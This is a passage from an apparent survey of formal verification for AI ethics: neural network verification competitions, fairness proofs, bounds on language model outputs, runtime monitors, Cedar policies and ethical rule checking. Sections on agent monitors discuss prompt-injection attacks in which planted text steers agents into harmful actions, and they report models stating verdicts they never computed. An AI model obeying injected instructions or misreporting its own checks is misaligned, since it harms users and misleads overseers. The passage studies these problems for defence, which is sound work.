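Eleven teams entered 13 programs in the 2026 competition. The main track had 3,373 questions, each made up of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with case splitting, similar to the two remedies above, and runs on graphics processors. It correctly answered 3,164 questions, or 94%.

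That share includes both proofs and counterexamples, so it isn't the share of networks that turned out to be safe. The program proved 1,982 properties (59% of the total) and refuted 1,182. Its results vary widely between sets of questions.

| What the networks do | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Refuted | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise aircraft how to turn (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
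| Certify that a controller stays safe | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Recognise objects indoors from a moving camera | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Recognise traffic signs | 905,000 to 1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classify small photographs with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classify large photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

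The largest network in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) had 138 million parameters, which are numbers set during training, such as weights. But size alone doesn't determine difficulty. The transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, were about two thousand times smaller, yet the winning tool left more than a third of the questions about them unanswered. One reason is that transformers contain more kinds of operation that straight lines fit poorly. Another is that the people who set the questions had already removed the easy ones, so the share of questions answered depends partly on which ones people choose to ask.

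The regions are often very small. In the indoor camera questions, which come from robotics, a typical region covers camera movements of a hundredth of a millimetre or turns of 0.00025 degrees, and a home robot moves its camera much further than that with every step.

Engineers have to train a network specifically to resist changes across larger regions, and this usually makes it less accurate. One network in the competition classifies small photographs into ten categories. With training for changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255, it labels 84% of test images correctly, and a program can prove robustness for 66%. With training for changes of up to 8 levels, the figures fall to 57% and 35%.

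A counterexample is easier to trust than a proof, because anyone can check it by running the network on it. A "proved" verdict can be wrong if the verification program has a bug or if rounding errors invalidate the proof. The program ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, 77 more than the winner, and no other program found a counterexample. But ACT also gave ten wrong answers in other parts of the main track. Kaulen and colleagues warn that the transformer questions may not reveal verification programs' mistakes, because the selection process had removed most of the cases with known counterexamples. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require programs to output proofs that other software can check.

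A correct proof of robustness does not show that the original label is right. If the network labels a photograph of an unconscious resident "empty floor", a verifier can prove that it gives every nearby image the same wrong label. The proof also covers only the regions someone chose to check. It therefore helps show that the ethical component receives true facts, but only for inputs close to correctly labelled examples.

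Proofs about learned controllers can establish more because the inputs are physical quantities with known ranges, such as speed and position. The 12 questions about certifying a controller cover every state within stated limits. Answering them shows whether the states that the network marks as safe respect the safety rule, and whether every step from such a state leads to another state marked as safe. This applies the deductive method to a network by checking whether any single step can break a condition. But the systems have only two to six variables, and the proofs assume that the equations for how the physical system moves are correct.

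### Fairness between individuals

Some properties of networks have ethical content of their own. Individual fairness means that similar people receive similar treatment. Verifiers usually work with a narrower version, in which changing only a protected attribute, such as race or gender, must not change the decision. For a network f whose inputs are a protected attribute a and other information x, the property is:

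For every x in the region and every pair of values a and a′, f(x, a) = f(x, a′).

*Correct-By-Construction* (2025) distinguishes local fairness, which usually concerns people similar to a given person, from global fairness, which covers every possible input.

To look for a violation, a verifier makes two copies of the network. It gives both copies the same x but different values of a, and searches for an x where one copy approves a loan and the other refuses it.

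Suppose a small network scores loan applicants using their income i and debt d, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and a protected attribute a that is 0 or 1. The score is i − max(0, d + 0.3a − 0.5), and the bank approves anyone with a score of at least 0.2. If an applicant's debt is no more than 0.2, the max term (a ReLU) is zero for either value of a, which proves individual fairness locally, for all applicants with debts in that range. But for an income of 0.4 and a debt of 0.6, the score is 0.3 when a = 0 and 0 when a = 1. The bank therefore approves one applicant and refuses another who differs only in the protected attribute, so the network is not fair globally.

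*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) presents PyFair, a program that automates this search. PyFair runs the paired network on a concrete input, records which way each branch of the calculation goes, and uses a logic solver to find an input that takes a different path. If it explores every path without finding a violation, and the encoding of the network is exact, it has proved that none exists. In practice the main obstacle is the number of paths, which grows with the number of uncertain units, and pairing a network that has 50 such units with its copy gives 100. PyFair is therefore better at finding unfair pairs than at ruling them out.

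Competition programs are also starting to handle questions that involve running a network twice, because the 2026 competition introduced a format that can express them directly. One set contains 50 questions about whether ACAS Xu's outputs always move in the expected direction when an input rises. Four of the five programs that attempted the set found counterexamples for all 50. Fairness questions require a similar comparison of two inputs.

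The fairness property is weak because a network that never receives the protected attribute satisfies it automatically. Such a network can still treat groups differently if it uses a postcode that reveals much the same information. A network that refuses everybody also satisfies the property.

### When one fairness proof rules out another

Because of these weaknesses, people also measure fairness by comparing error rates between groups. Suppose a bank uses a classifier to flag applicants who are likely to default. Three rates describe its performance, and a fourth describes the group:

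- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who really would default.
- The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of people who would default but whom the classifier doesn't flag.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who would repay but whom it flags anyway.
- The base rate p is the share of the group who would default.

It may seem reasonable to require all three of the classifier's rates to be the same for every group. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that this is usually impossible, because the rates are connected:

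FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The identity follows from counting people. In a group of N people, Np would default, and the classifier correctly flags Np(1 − FNR) of them. For each person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly. Dividing the number of wrongly flagged people by the N(1 − p) people who would repay gives the formula.

Suppose somebody proves that a classifier has a positive predictive value of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2.

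| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |

A reliable applicant in group A is four times as likely to be refused as one in group B. Proving that two of the measures are equal across the groups therefore also proves that the third is not. All three can be equal only if the groups have the same base rate or the classifier never flags anyone wrongly. Better verification software cannot help, because the specifications conflict with each other.

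Somebody has to decide whether equal PPV or equal FPR matters more. The bank may care that flagged applicants default at the same rate in each group, while an applicant who would repay may care more about the chance of a wrongful refusal. Both measures describe a population rather than a single input, so a proof about them must assume something about who applies. If a recession raises the default rate in one group, the proved rates may no longer hold.

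### What has been proved about language models

A language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for each possible next token. Ideally, one would prove that it never gives a harmful answer to any prompt. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains why this is infeasible if "any prompt" means every token sequence up to a certain length. A verifier that can only submit prompts and read the answers may have to try them all. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 6.4 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token prompts. Testing all of them at a million per second would take about 200,000 years.

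A verifier that examines the network's weights can cover many inputs at once, as interval bounds do. But the competition's results suggest that this is difficult even for small transformers, and today's chatbot models are far larger. Researchers have therefore proved narrower results.

One approach is to verify a small classifier that works alongside a language model. A set of competition questions called safeNLP is about recognising requests for medical advice and messages from users asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which a network with about 4,000 parameters then classifies. To create a region, the researchers reworded a sentence in various ways, converted all the versions into numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The best programs answered all 1,080 questions, proving that the classifier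 gives the right answer throughout the box in 418 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 662.

A counterexample is a point in the box and might not correspond to any sentence. A proof covers the rewordings that the researchers generated, but a user may word the same question in a way that falls outside the box. The proof also does not cover the large model that turns sentences into numbers, or the chatbot's reply.

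*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) analyses the actual answers of large models, but only for one prompt at a time. Its program calculates guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability that the answer satisfies a given test. It builds a tree of possible answers, always exploring the most probable unfinished one next. Answers that pass the test raise the lower bound, and answers that fail reduce the upper bound, which starts at 1.

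Suppose a stranger asks a home robot's language model whether the resident is alone, and an answer is acceptable only if it doesn't reveal this. The first token is "Sorry" with probability 0.7 and "Yes" with probability 0.2. After "Sorry", the model ends its answer with probability 0.9, so the complete answer "Sorry" is acceptable and has probability 0.63. After "Yes", it ends its answer with probability 0.8, so the complete answer "Yes" is unacceptable and has probability 0.16. The probability of an acceptable answer is therefore at least 0.63 and at most 1 − 0.16 = 0.84. If the designers require at least 0.9, these three runs of the model are enough to prove that it does not meet this requirement, although answers with a total probability of 0.21 remain unexplored.

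This proof is deterministic because it doesn't depend on which answers the model gives in a test. Wadhwa and colleagues applied the method to five models with between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters, testing for leaks of private information, insecure code and toxic language. The method found up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as one based on sampling answers, with fewer runs of the model.

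Proving that a prompt is safe is harder. To show that at least 99.9% of answers are acceptable, the program has to explore answers with a total probability of 99.9%, and for a long reply that probability may be spread over an enormous number of wordings. The proof also relies on the test for acceptable answers, which may be a learned classifier. If the classifier wrongly accepts a toxic answer, that answer counts as acceptable in the bounds. The result covers only one exact prompt, so the same question in different words needs a new proof.

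Statistical certificates cover more prompts but give a weaker guarantee. Researchers draw prompts at random from a stated distribution, run the model and calculate how often it is likely to fail. If 1,000 random prompts produce no harmful answers, they can claim with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful answers is below about 0.3%, because a rate of 0.3% would produce at least one harmful answer in about 95% of such tests (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). A service that answers a million similar prompts a day could still give almost 3,000 harmful answers a day. The certificate doesn't cover unusual prompts that people choose deliberately, unless the distribution includes them.

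Wadhwa and colleagues list statistical certificates for bias, for risks in longer conversations and for the way AI agents select tools. They also combine the two methods by calculating guaranteed bounds for each of a random sample of prompts. In their tests, they added different adversarial instructions to the same requests. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of these contexts were risky for every model and every task. The bounds for each sampled prompt are proved, but the 42% figure is a statistical estimate for the distribution they chose.

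Some results that look like proofs include a step that rests on testing. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether GPT-2's most likely next token stays the same when the numbers representing the prompt change slightly. The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor. In tests with a factor of 1.5, it wrongly declared some predictions stable. With a factor of 2, it made no such errors in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but the share of predictions that passed at one size of change fell from 54% to 40%. These checks are good evidence that a factor of 2 is large enough, but they don't prove that it always is.

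### Proofs based on how a network works

Interval bounds and case splitting treat a network only as arithmetic, whereas mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what procedure the weights carry out. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) used such explanations to shorten proofs about small transformers that read several numbers and output the largest.

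One could prove the model's exact accuracy on four numbers between 0 and 63 by running it on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs. But if its weights show that it attends most to the largest number and copies that number to the output, a verifier can instead check how much more attention each number gets than each smaller one, which involves only a few thousand pairs. The verifier assumes the worst case for everything this explanation leaves out. The resulting proof guarantees a minimum accuracy that is usually lower than the real figure, but it requires much less computation.

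If the explanation is wrong, the guarantee still holds, because the verifier works from the actual weights, but the guaranteed accuracy becomes too low to be useful. The proof therefore also tests the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using proofs this way, citing further work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

Gross and colleagues found that the parts of a network that have no evident structure are the main obstacle. Each part may have only a small effect, but a proof that assumes the worst about all of them has to add these effects together, and the total can exceed the effect of the part that the explanation covers. Their transformers had a single layer and lacked some standard parts of a language model. The task also had one correct answer for every input, so "accuracy" had an exact meaning, whereas nobody has an equally exact definition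 of a considerate reply to a frightened resident.

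## What can be proved about a system's outputs and actions?

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model answers every prompt acceptably. But if a separate program checks each action the model proposes and allows only those that pass, the model doesn't need to be verified. This works because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone given 83 and 97 can check them in a minute without trusting whoever found them.

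### Proof-carrying code

In the 1990s the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee applied this idea to programs from strangers. In proof-carrying code, the owner of a computer publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only the memory assigned to it. A supplier sends a program with a proof that the program obeys the policy. The owner's computer works out from the program what needs proving, then checks that the proof establishes it.

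For example, if a program reads entry i of a list with ten entries, the proof must show that i is between 0 and 9 whenever the program reaches that line. Tampering with the program changes what needs proving, so the old proof fails unless the altered program is also safe. The owner has to trust the policy, the proof checker and the software that works out what needs proving, but not the supplier. These three belong to the trusted base, which is everything that a proof assumes.

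An AI can also supply both the program and the proof. For example, an AI system wrote lean-zip, a compression program, along with a proof that Lean could check. But most ethically important outputs are messages, payments and movements, which lack the precise meaning that programs have.

### From a written rule to a blocked action

Suppose a home robot's language model can use tools, which are programs that send emails, make payments or unlock doors. The household forbids the robot to send anyone the resident's medical notes without her consent. Enforcing this rule takes four steps.

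1. Somebody translates the rule into a formula. If ⧫ means "now or at some earlier point", one version is □∀r (send(notes, r) → ⧫consent(r)). Always, for every recipient r, if the robot sends r the notes, the resident has at some point consented to r having them.
2. The model proposes an action, such as emailing a summary of her care to her nephew. A program turns this into symbols: send(notes, nephew).
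3. A runtime monitor, which is a program that checks each action against the formula while the system runs, searches the record of earlier events for consent(nephew).
4. If the record contains no consent, the monitor blocks the email. Otherwise the email goes out.

*Soteria* (2026) describes a system of this kind that also prepares a verified backup plan for the model to follow if an action is blocked.

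The formula in step 1 is flawed because it requires only that the resident consented once. If she consented in March and withdrew her consent in April, the formula still allows the robot to send the notes in May. A better version requires that she has not withdrawn consent since she last gave it. Step 2 can also fail, for example if the program labels the summary as an ordinary message instead of as medical notes.

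Step 3 is the most reliable. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) ran monitors over existing records of language models using tools. Four monitors, one with a core verified in Isabelle, flagged the same 347 of 483 recorded attacks.

The same study shows that a monitor's results depend heavily on what the records contain. One set of records comes from AgentDojo, a collection of tests in which planted text is meant to steer a model into a harmful action. For these, Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before a certain type of risky action, such as a deletion or payment. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the monitor flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%), but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). In the banking tasks, it flagged 97% of successful attacks and 79% of harmless runs. The records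 contain no approvals, so the monitor flagged every action of a risky type, whether or not anyone had approved it.

Their first attempt at turning actions into symbols also mistakenly treated the letters "ack" in a tool's name as a sign of approval, although those letters appear in the names of unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. Before the team corrected this and a similar error, the monitor flagged only 61.6% of successful attacks.

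### How often translation into logic goes wrong

Language models can now translate rules into formulas, though they make mistakes. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had six models translate 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each, and checked all 450 formulas by hand. The best model, GPT 5.2, was right in 83% of its attempts and the weakest in 63%. Newer models may do better.

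Some of the shortest requirements were the hardest. One allows a manual override except under either of two conditions, and only 17% of the translations were correct. A typical wrong answer had this form:

□((mode selected ∧ ¬exception₁ ∧ ¬exception₂) → ○override allowed)

This formula requires the system to allow the override when neither exception applies. When an exception applies, the left side is false, so the formula is true whatever the system does, and a system that allowed the override would pass. To rule this out, the formula has to state that whenever the override is allowed, neither exception applies. Another difficult requirement was that only the person who started a call may talk and everyone else may only listen. The models got it right 27% of the time. Many ethical rules consist of permissions, exceptions and different rights for different people, so the average over all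 15 requirements may overstate how often the models would get such rules right.

Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, tested the whole process on real non-disclosure agreements. Five models each translated contract clauses and claims about them into logic. A solver (a program that decides whether a set of formulas can all be true) then determined whether each clause implied the claim, contradicted it or did neither. The results were correct in 42% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. Always giving the most common answer would have been correct in 48%.

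Some of these errors are not mistranslations, because contracts leave a lot unstated. For example, it can be unclear whether a clause covering information disclosed in any form applies to something said aloud. Even the two people who labelled the cases agreed only 81% of the time.

The team also prompted the models to run the logic themselves. The models sometimes gave verdicts without running it, and these verdicts disagreed with the solver's. A model's statement that it has checked its own action therefore can't replace a check by a separate program.

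Step 2 can also introduce errors. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) tested three older translation systems from start to finish and found that between 26% and 60% of their formulas were correct. The weakest part was connecting words to the system's own symbols, such as working out which stored item "her notes" refers to.

One response is to err on the side of strictness, because a formula that a monitor enforces doesn't have to match the rule exactly as long as it is at least as strict. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) have a language model produce several candidate formulas, which a solver then orders from stricter to looser. The process starts with a strict formula that satisfies the rule, and a model decides whether the extra cases allowed by the next, looser formula also satisfy the rule. A mistaken "no" leaves a formula that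 is stricter than necessary, but a mistaken "yes" can let violations through.

Amazon reports that experts judged its own method's choice safe in all 20 cases they examined, whereas choosing the most common translation was unsafe in five. In a further 152 cases, Acar and Goldweber confirmed three unsafe choices. There may be more, because they inspected only the cases that another model had flagged.

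Making one rule stricter can also cause the robot to break another. If a formula forbids the robot from sending the notes to anybody, the robot can't send them without consent, but it also can't tell a paramedic about an allergy.

Another response is to translate the formula back into ordinary language, translate the result into logic again and have a solver compare the two formulas. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tested this on Texas statutes. A mismatch shows that something went wrong, but a match is weaker evidence that the translation is right, because a model that misreads "except" the same way both times will also produce matching formulas.

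### Verified authorization policies

People can avoid this translation problem by writing the rules in a formal language themselves. Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), is designed for writing rules about who may do what in a computer system. A care home might write one policy that permits carers to read residents' notes, and another that forbids anyone from reading psychiatric notes unless the resident has consented. If a carer requests psychiatric notes without the resident's consent, both policies apply.

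Cedar's developers proved in Lean that Cedar denies a request if any "forbid" policy applies, and allows one only if at least one "permit" policy applies. So the carer can't read the notes, whatever other policies the care home adds. If nobody has written a policy about a new kind of record, Cedar denies access to it.

These theorems are about a model of Cedar written in Lean, while the version that companies use is written in the programming language Rust. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that the developers check whether the two agree by running both on random requests and comparing the answers, which does not prove that they always agree. The paper also reports that the team found and fixed four bugs while modelling and verifying the part of Cedar that checks policies for mistakes.

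Cedar also has an exact translation into logic, so a solver can compare two sets of policies. *Cedar* (2024) gives the example of confirming that a rewritten set grants exactly the same permissions as the old one. A care home could use this to prove that tidying up its rules hasn't given anyone new access to residents' notes.

A language model that can reach the notes only through Cedar is subject to the same limits, regardless of how it generates its requests. But Cedar only allows or denies requests. If the record of consent is wrong, Cedar applies its rules correctly but gives the wrong result. It also does not control what a model says about notes it was allowed to read.

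### Checking a chatbot's answers

AWS also sells a service that checks a chatbot's answers against an organisation's written policy. An, Bayless and colleagues describe how it works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. Language models first translate the policy into logical rules, which experts can correct. When the chatbot answers a question, three models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a claim. If the translations agree, a solver compares them with the rules. The claim is valid if the rules and premises imply it, invalid if they imply the opposite, and undecided if they imply neither. If the premises contradict the rules, the service reports that the situation is impossible.

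In one example, a park charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors may pay up to half the price in credits, which cost 60 cents for each dollar of admission, but using credits limits the discount to 25%. A 10% tax applies to the final expense. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough, and a chatbot answers that it isn't.

The chatbot is right if the visitor doesn't use credits, because the total is ($22.50 + $10) × 1.1 = $35.75. With credits the price is $28.125 + $10 = $38.125, which the visitor can pay with 15 credits, which cost $9, and $23.125 in cash. That comes to $32.125, or about $35.34 with tax, so the visitor can get in. The solver found this case and reported that the chatbot's answer didn't follow from the rules. An and colleagues also had two language models judge the answer, and both accepted it.

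AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The later paper also reports a figure above 99%, but it measures something else. The paper's results cover 1,689 decisions about answers to policy questions, made using rules that no expert had corrected.

| | Service approved | Service did not approve |
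|---|---|---|
| Answer was valid | 169 | 962 |
| Answer was not valid | 10 | 548 |

An and colleagues define "soundness" as the share of all decisions that are not wrongful approvals, which comes to 99.4% (1 − 10/1,689). A service that never approved anything would score 100% on this measure. The service recognised only 14.9% of the valid answers, and 10 of its 179 approvals (5.6%) were wrong. Nobody outside Amazon appears to have published a measurement.

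The low recognition rate may be acceptable where a wrongful approval does far more harm than a delay, because a person can review the answers the service doesn't approve. Several hours spent correcting the rules for an airline's refund policy by hand raised the number of valid answers the service recognised from 11 to 20 out of 44, and it approved none of 18 invalid answers. With a sample that small, though, even a service that wrongly approved 15% of invalid answers in the long run would approve none about one time in twenty.

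Checking can also expose mistakes in the rules. Under the airline's policy, passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, with exceptions listed later. The automatic translation turned both the general rule and the exceptions into absolute rules, so a passenger who was denied boarding would be both entitled to a refund and not entitled to one. The service reported this situation as impossible and identified the two rules responsible.

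### Ranked values in "Formal Raising"

In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) propose a checker for ethical values. Developers would write selected values as properties that a program can check, and use these properties to train a model and to choose between the actions it proposes.

| Property | Priority |
|---|---|
| Protection of life | 100 |
| Avoid serious harm | 90 |
| Non-discrimination | Hard rule |
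| Respect autonomy | 70 |
| Non-manipulation | 60 |
| Truthfulness | 50 |
| Privacy | 40 |
| Commitments | 30 |

The program compares actions much as Ethan, the aircraft program, compares plans, choosing between them by the most serious difference in their violations. The priority numbers only rank the properties, so life doesn't count twice as much as truthfulness. Any action that breaks a hard rule ranks below any action that doesn't. If two actions violate the same properties, the program reports that it can't choose between them under its rules, so that a person can decide.

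In the main example, an attacker asks an AI where somebody is. Telling the truth would endanger the person's life (priority 100), while giving a false location would violate only truthfulness (priority 50), so the program chooses the lie. This exception follows from the priority order of the two properties, not from an explicit rule that permits lying to save a life. The program still records that the lie violates truthfulness.

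The AI chooses the lie partly because it has only two options. If it could refuse to answer without putting the person in danger, refusal would violate neither property and would rank above both. As with Ethan, the choice depends on which actions people have proposed and how they have labelled the consequences. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that if the system mislabels manipulation as ordinary persuasion, correct reasoning can still lead to an inappropriate choice.

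Some of their rules concern the order of events, and they write these in the style of the Property Specification Language (PSL), which chip designers use. The authorization rule is:

always (dangerous_action → authorized)

Another part of the system has to set "authorized" to true only after a person has given valid approval, and set it back to false afterwards. Otherwise, permission to unlock a door in the morning would allow a payment in the afternoon. Kekatos and colleagues' rules for deletions and payments can avoid this by naming the specific action that somebody approved.

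The emergency rule is meant to guarantee help within a fixed number of steps:

always (life_threat_detected → next_a[1..2](assistance))

In standard PSL, "next_a" requires the condition at every step in the range, whereas "next_e" requires it at at least one step. The printed rule therefore requires assistance at both of the next two steps, so a robot that called an ambulance at the first step and had nothing left to do at the second would break it. Drechsler and Plump call the formula illustrative and say its exact form depends on the version of PSL. But the example shows that even specialists can write a formula that differs from their description of it.

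They implemented the comparison in C and illustrated it with scenarios whose consequences they labelled by hand. They don't prove anything about the program or test it with a trained model. At least one useful theorem would be easy to prove, which is that the program's preferences are transitive. Each action has a list of violation counts, one for each priority, and the program compares these lists like words in a dictionary. Its preferences therefore can't form a cycle like the one that left Bremner and colleagues' component with nothing to select.

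### What one record can show

Even a perfect monitor can check only some kinds of rule, because it has only the record of what has happened so far. That record proves a rule has been broken if nothing that happens later could satisfy the rule.

A rule is a safety property if, whenever a run breaks it, the record up to some point is enough to show the violation. The consent rule is a safety property because once the robot sends the notes without consent, it has broken the rule, and a later apology doesn't change that. If a monitor blocks every action that would break the rule, one can prove by deduction that the rule always holds. A record without violations doesn't prove this, since the robot could still break the rule tomorrow. The proof is about symbols, so it applies to the real emails only if the symbols describe them correctly.

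A liveness property requires that something eventually happen, so no finite record can refute it. Suppose the rule is that the nephew's copy is eventually deleted after the resident withdraws her consent. A record can confirm the deletion once it happens, but a year without deletion doesn't break the rule, because the copy could still be deleted the next day.

A deadline solves this problem. Adding "within 24 hours" makes the deletion rule a safety property, because any violation is visible in the record once 24 hours have passed. Drechsler and Plump's emergency rule is a safety property for the same reason. Some checkers cannot enforce even rules with deadlines. For example, *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes policies that can require an earlier event, such as approval, but not a later one.

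Even a monitor that recognises a violation may not be able to prevent it. It can block a forbidden email, but blocking doesn't help when the system hasn't made a required call to an ambulance. The monitor then needs an action of its own that it can take before the deadline, and that action has to work.

### Requirements that compare several runs

Other requirements can't be judged from any single record, however long. Suppose a stranger at the door asks the home robot whether the resident is alone. She is either alone or with her son, and the robot can either refuse to say or reply "Her son is here." Here are three possible robots.

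| Robot | Resident is alone | Son is present | Does the reply reveal which? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refuses | Refuses | No |
| B | "Her son is here" | "Her son is here" | No |
| C | Refuses | "Her son is here" | Yes |

Robot C never lies or mentions that the resident is alone, but a stranger who knows how it works can infer from a refusal that she is alone. A check that judges one run at a time can't detect this. It has to accept both of robot A's runs and both of robot B's, since neither robot reveals anything. Each of robot C's runs is identical to one of these, so the check accepts robot C's runs too.

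Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term "hyperproperties" for requirements on a whole set of runs. One example is non-disclosure, which requires that any two runs that differ only in the secret look the same to an outsider. Individual fairness has the same form, with the protected attribute in place of the secret.

There are two ways to deal with a hyperproperty while a system is running. One is to enforce a stricter rule on each run separately, such as always refusing to say who is at home. This guarantees non-disclosure on that question, but it also stops the robot from telling a visiting nurse. The other is to run the system again with only the secret or the protected attribute changed and compare the answers, much as fairness verifiers compare two copies of a network. A difference can expose a violation, but matching answers show only that this pair matches. Language models'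 output is also often partly random, so two answers may differ by chance, and a fair comparison needs many runs of each version.

### Honesty, consent, privacy and fairness

Each of these words covers several requirements, and a monitor can judge some of them better than others.

| Requirement | Kind | What a monitor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Consent: never send the notes unless consent is in force | Safety | Block each violation |
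| Consent: eventually delete the notes after consent ends | Liveness | Confirm deletion, but never show that it won't happen |
| Privacy: never send the notes to anyone outside a list | Safety | Block each violation |
| Privacy: reveal nothing about the resident's illness | Hyperproperty | Find violations by comparing runs |
| Fairness: treat people who differ only in a protected attribute alike | Hyperproperty | Find violations by comparing runs |
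| Fairness: make equally many mistakes in each group | Depends on many decisions | Estimate the rates once the outcomes are known |
| Honesty: never claim to have checked a record without doing so | Safety | Block each violation |
| Honesty: never say anything the system believes is false | Safety, if beliefs are recorded | Block violations only if it can read the beliefs |

Consent is best suited to monitoring because a system can record when someone gives or withdraws it. Recording whether the person understood what she agreed to is harder. In *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health*, Adedeji, Farayola and colleagues (2026) wrote formal rules for research that looks for signs of mental illness in people's financial data. Their consent rule requires that a participant is informed, has the capacity to decide and agrees voluntarily. They represent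 each condition as a yes-or-no symbol, and point out that judging capacity may take a clinician.

They then added scenarios that broke the rules, such as using data after consent had ended, and each time a solver found a contradiction. This confirms that the formulas forbid what they should, but it doesn't test any real system. The solver also confirmed that the rules are consistent with each other, but the example it found was a system that collected no data. A separate test showed that the rules allow data collection when all the conditions are met.

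Their fairness rule requires a responsible system to be "Fair", which is another yes-or-no symbol. Drechsler and Plump similarly treat discrimination as a label on a single action. In both cases, fairness looks like a safety property only because somebody has to compare people's treatment beforehand and supply the answer. Error rates are harder to specify. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, points out that basic temporal logic can't count, so a limit on the rate of false alarms over a period needs a more expressive language.

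Checking honesty depends most on what the system records. Drechsler and Plump define truthfulness as not deliberately stating something one believes to be false. In a BDI agent, a monitor can compare a statement with the stored beliefs. A language model has no explicit list of beliefs, and its output alone doesn't show whether a false statement is a lie or a mistake. Claims about the system's own actions are easier to check. *AgentLTL* (2026) gives the example of two runs that end with the same answer but have different records of tool use, because the model searched its sources in only one of them. So if a home robot is about to tell the resident that it has checked her prescription, a monitor can look for that check in the record and block the sentence if it isn't there.

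## Can a proof show that the ethical rules are the right ones?

Proofs about an ethical component take its rules as given, so they cannot show that the rules are right. A monitor has the same limit, because it can enforce a bad rule as perfectly as a good one. Dennis and Fisher encountered this problem in their own work, when a program for running a smart home would not evacuate people from a fire.

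### The smart home that would not evacuate

The program, Juno, is a new version of HERA, a software library for judging actions by several moral theories. Here it used the principle of double effect, which concerns actions with both good and bad consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes an early source, Thomas Aquinas, who held that using force in self-defence is lawful if the aim is to save one's own life and the force is moderate. Modern versions of the principle add that the harm must not be the means to the good.

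The home can switch on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. Its causal model says when each consequence holds:

- The lights are on if the home switches them on.
- People can see if the lights are on or it is daylight.
- People leave the house if the home attempts an evacuation and they can see.
- People are safe if they leave the house or there is no danger in it.

The printed model has no rule for determining when there is danger, although the framework requires such a rule for every consequence. Dennis's earlier slides, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, include the missing rule, which is that a fire causes danger.

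The model assigns each consequence a utility, a number for how good or bad it is. People's safety has a utility of +10, and the lights being on has a utility of −1 because they use resources. Consequences with no stated utility count as 0. The model also lists what each action is intended to achieve. The evacuation attempt is meant to make people leave, and switching on the lights is meant to result in the lights being on.

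Suppose a fire starts at night. Switching on the lights and evacuating gives a total utility of 10 − 1 = 9. Trying to evacuate in the dark gives 0, because nobody can see the way out. Switching on the lights alone gives −1, and doing nothing gives 0. A program that simply added up utilities would therefore do both.

The principle of double effect instead sets five conditions. The table gives them in the form used in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) and applies them to doing both actions. Here u(c) is the utility of c, and x ⇝ y means that x causes y, that is, x and y both hold and y would not have held without x.

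| Condition | In symbols | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The action itself is not bad | u(a) ≥ 0 | Met, since neither action has a cost of its own |
| No intended consequence is bad | u(c) ≥ 0 for every intended c | Not met, since the lights being on is intended and has utility −1 |
| Some intended consequence is good | u(c) > 0 for some intended c | Not met, since people leaving has utility 0 and the lights −1 |
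| No bad consequence is a means to a good one | never x ⇝ y with u(x) < 0 and u(y) > 0 | Not met, since the lights (−1) are a means to safety (+10) |
| The consequences are good on balance | total utility > 0 | Met, since the total is 9 |

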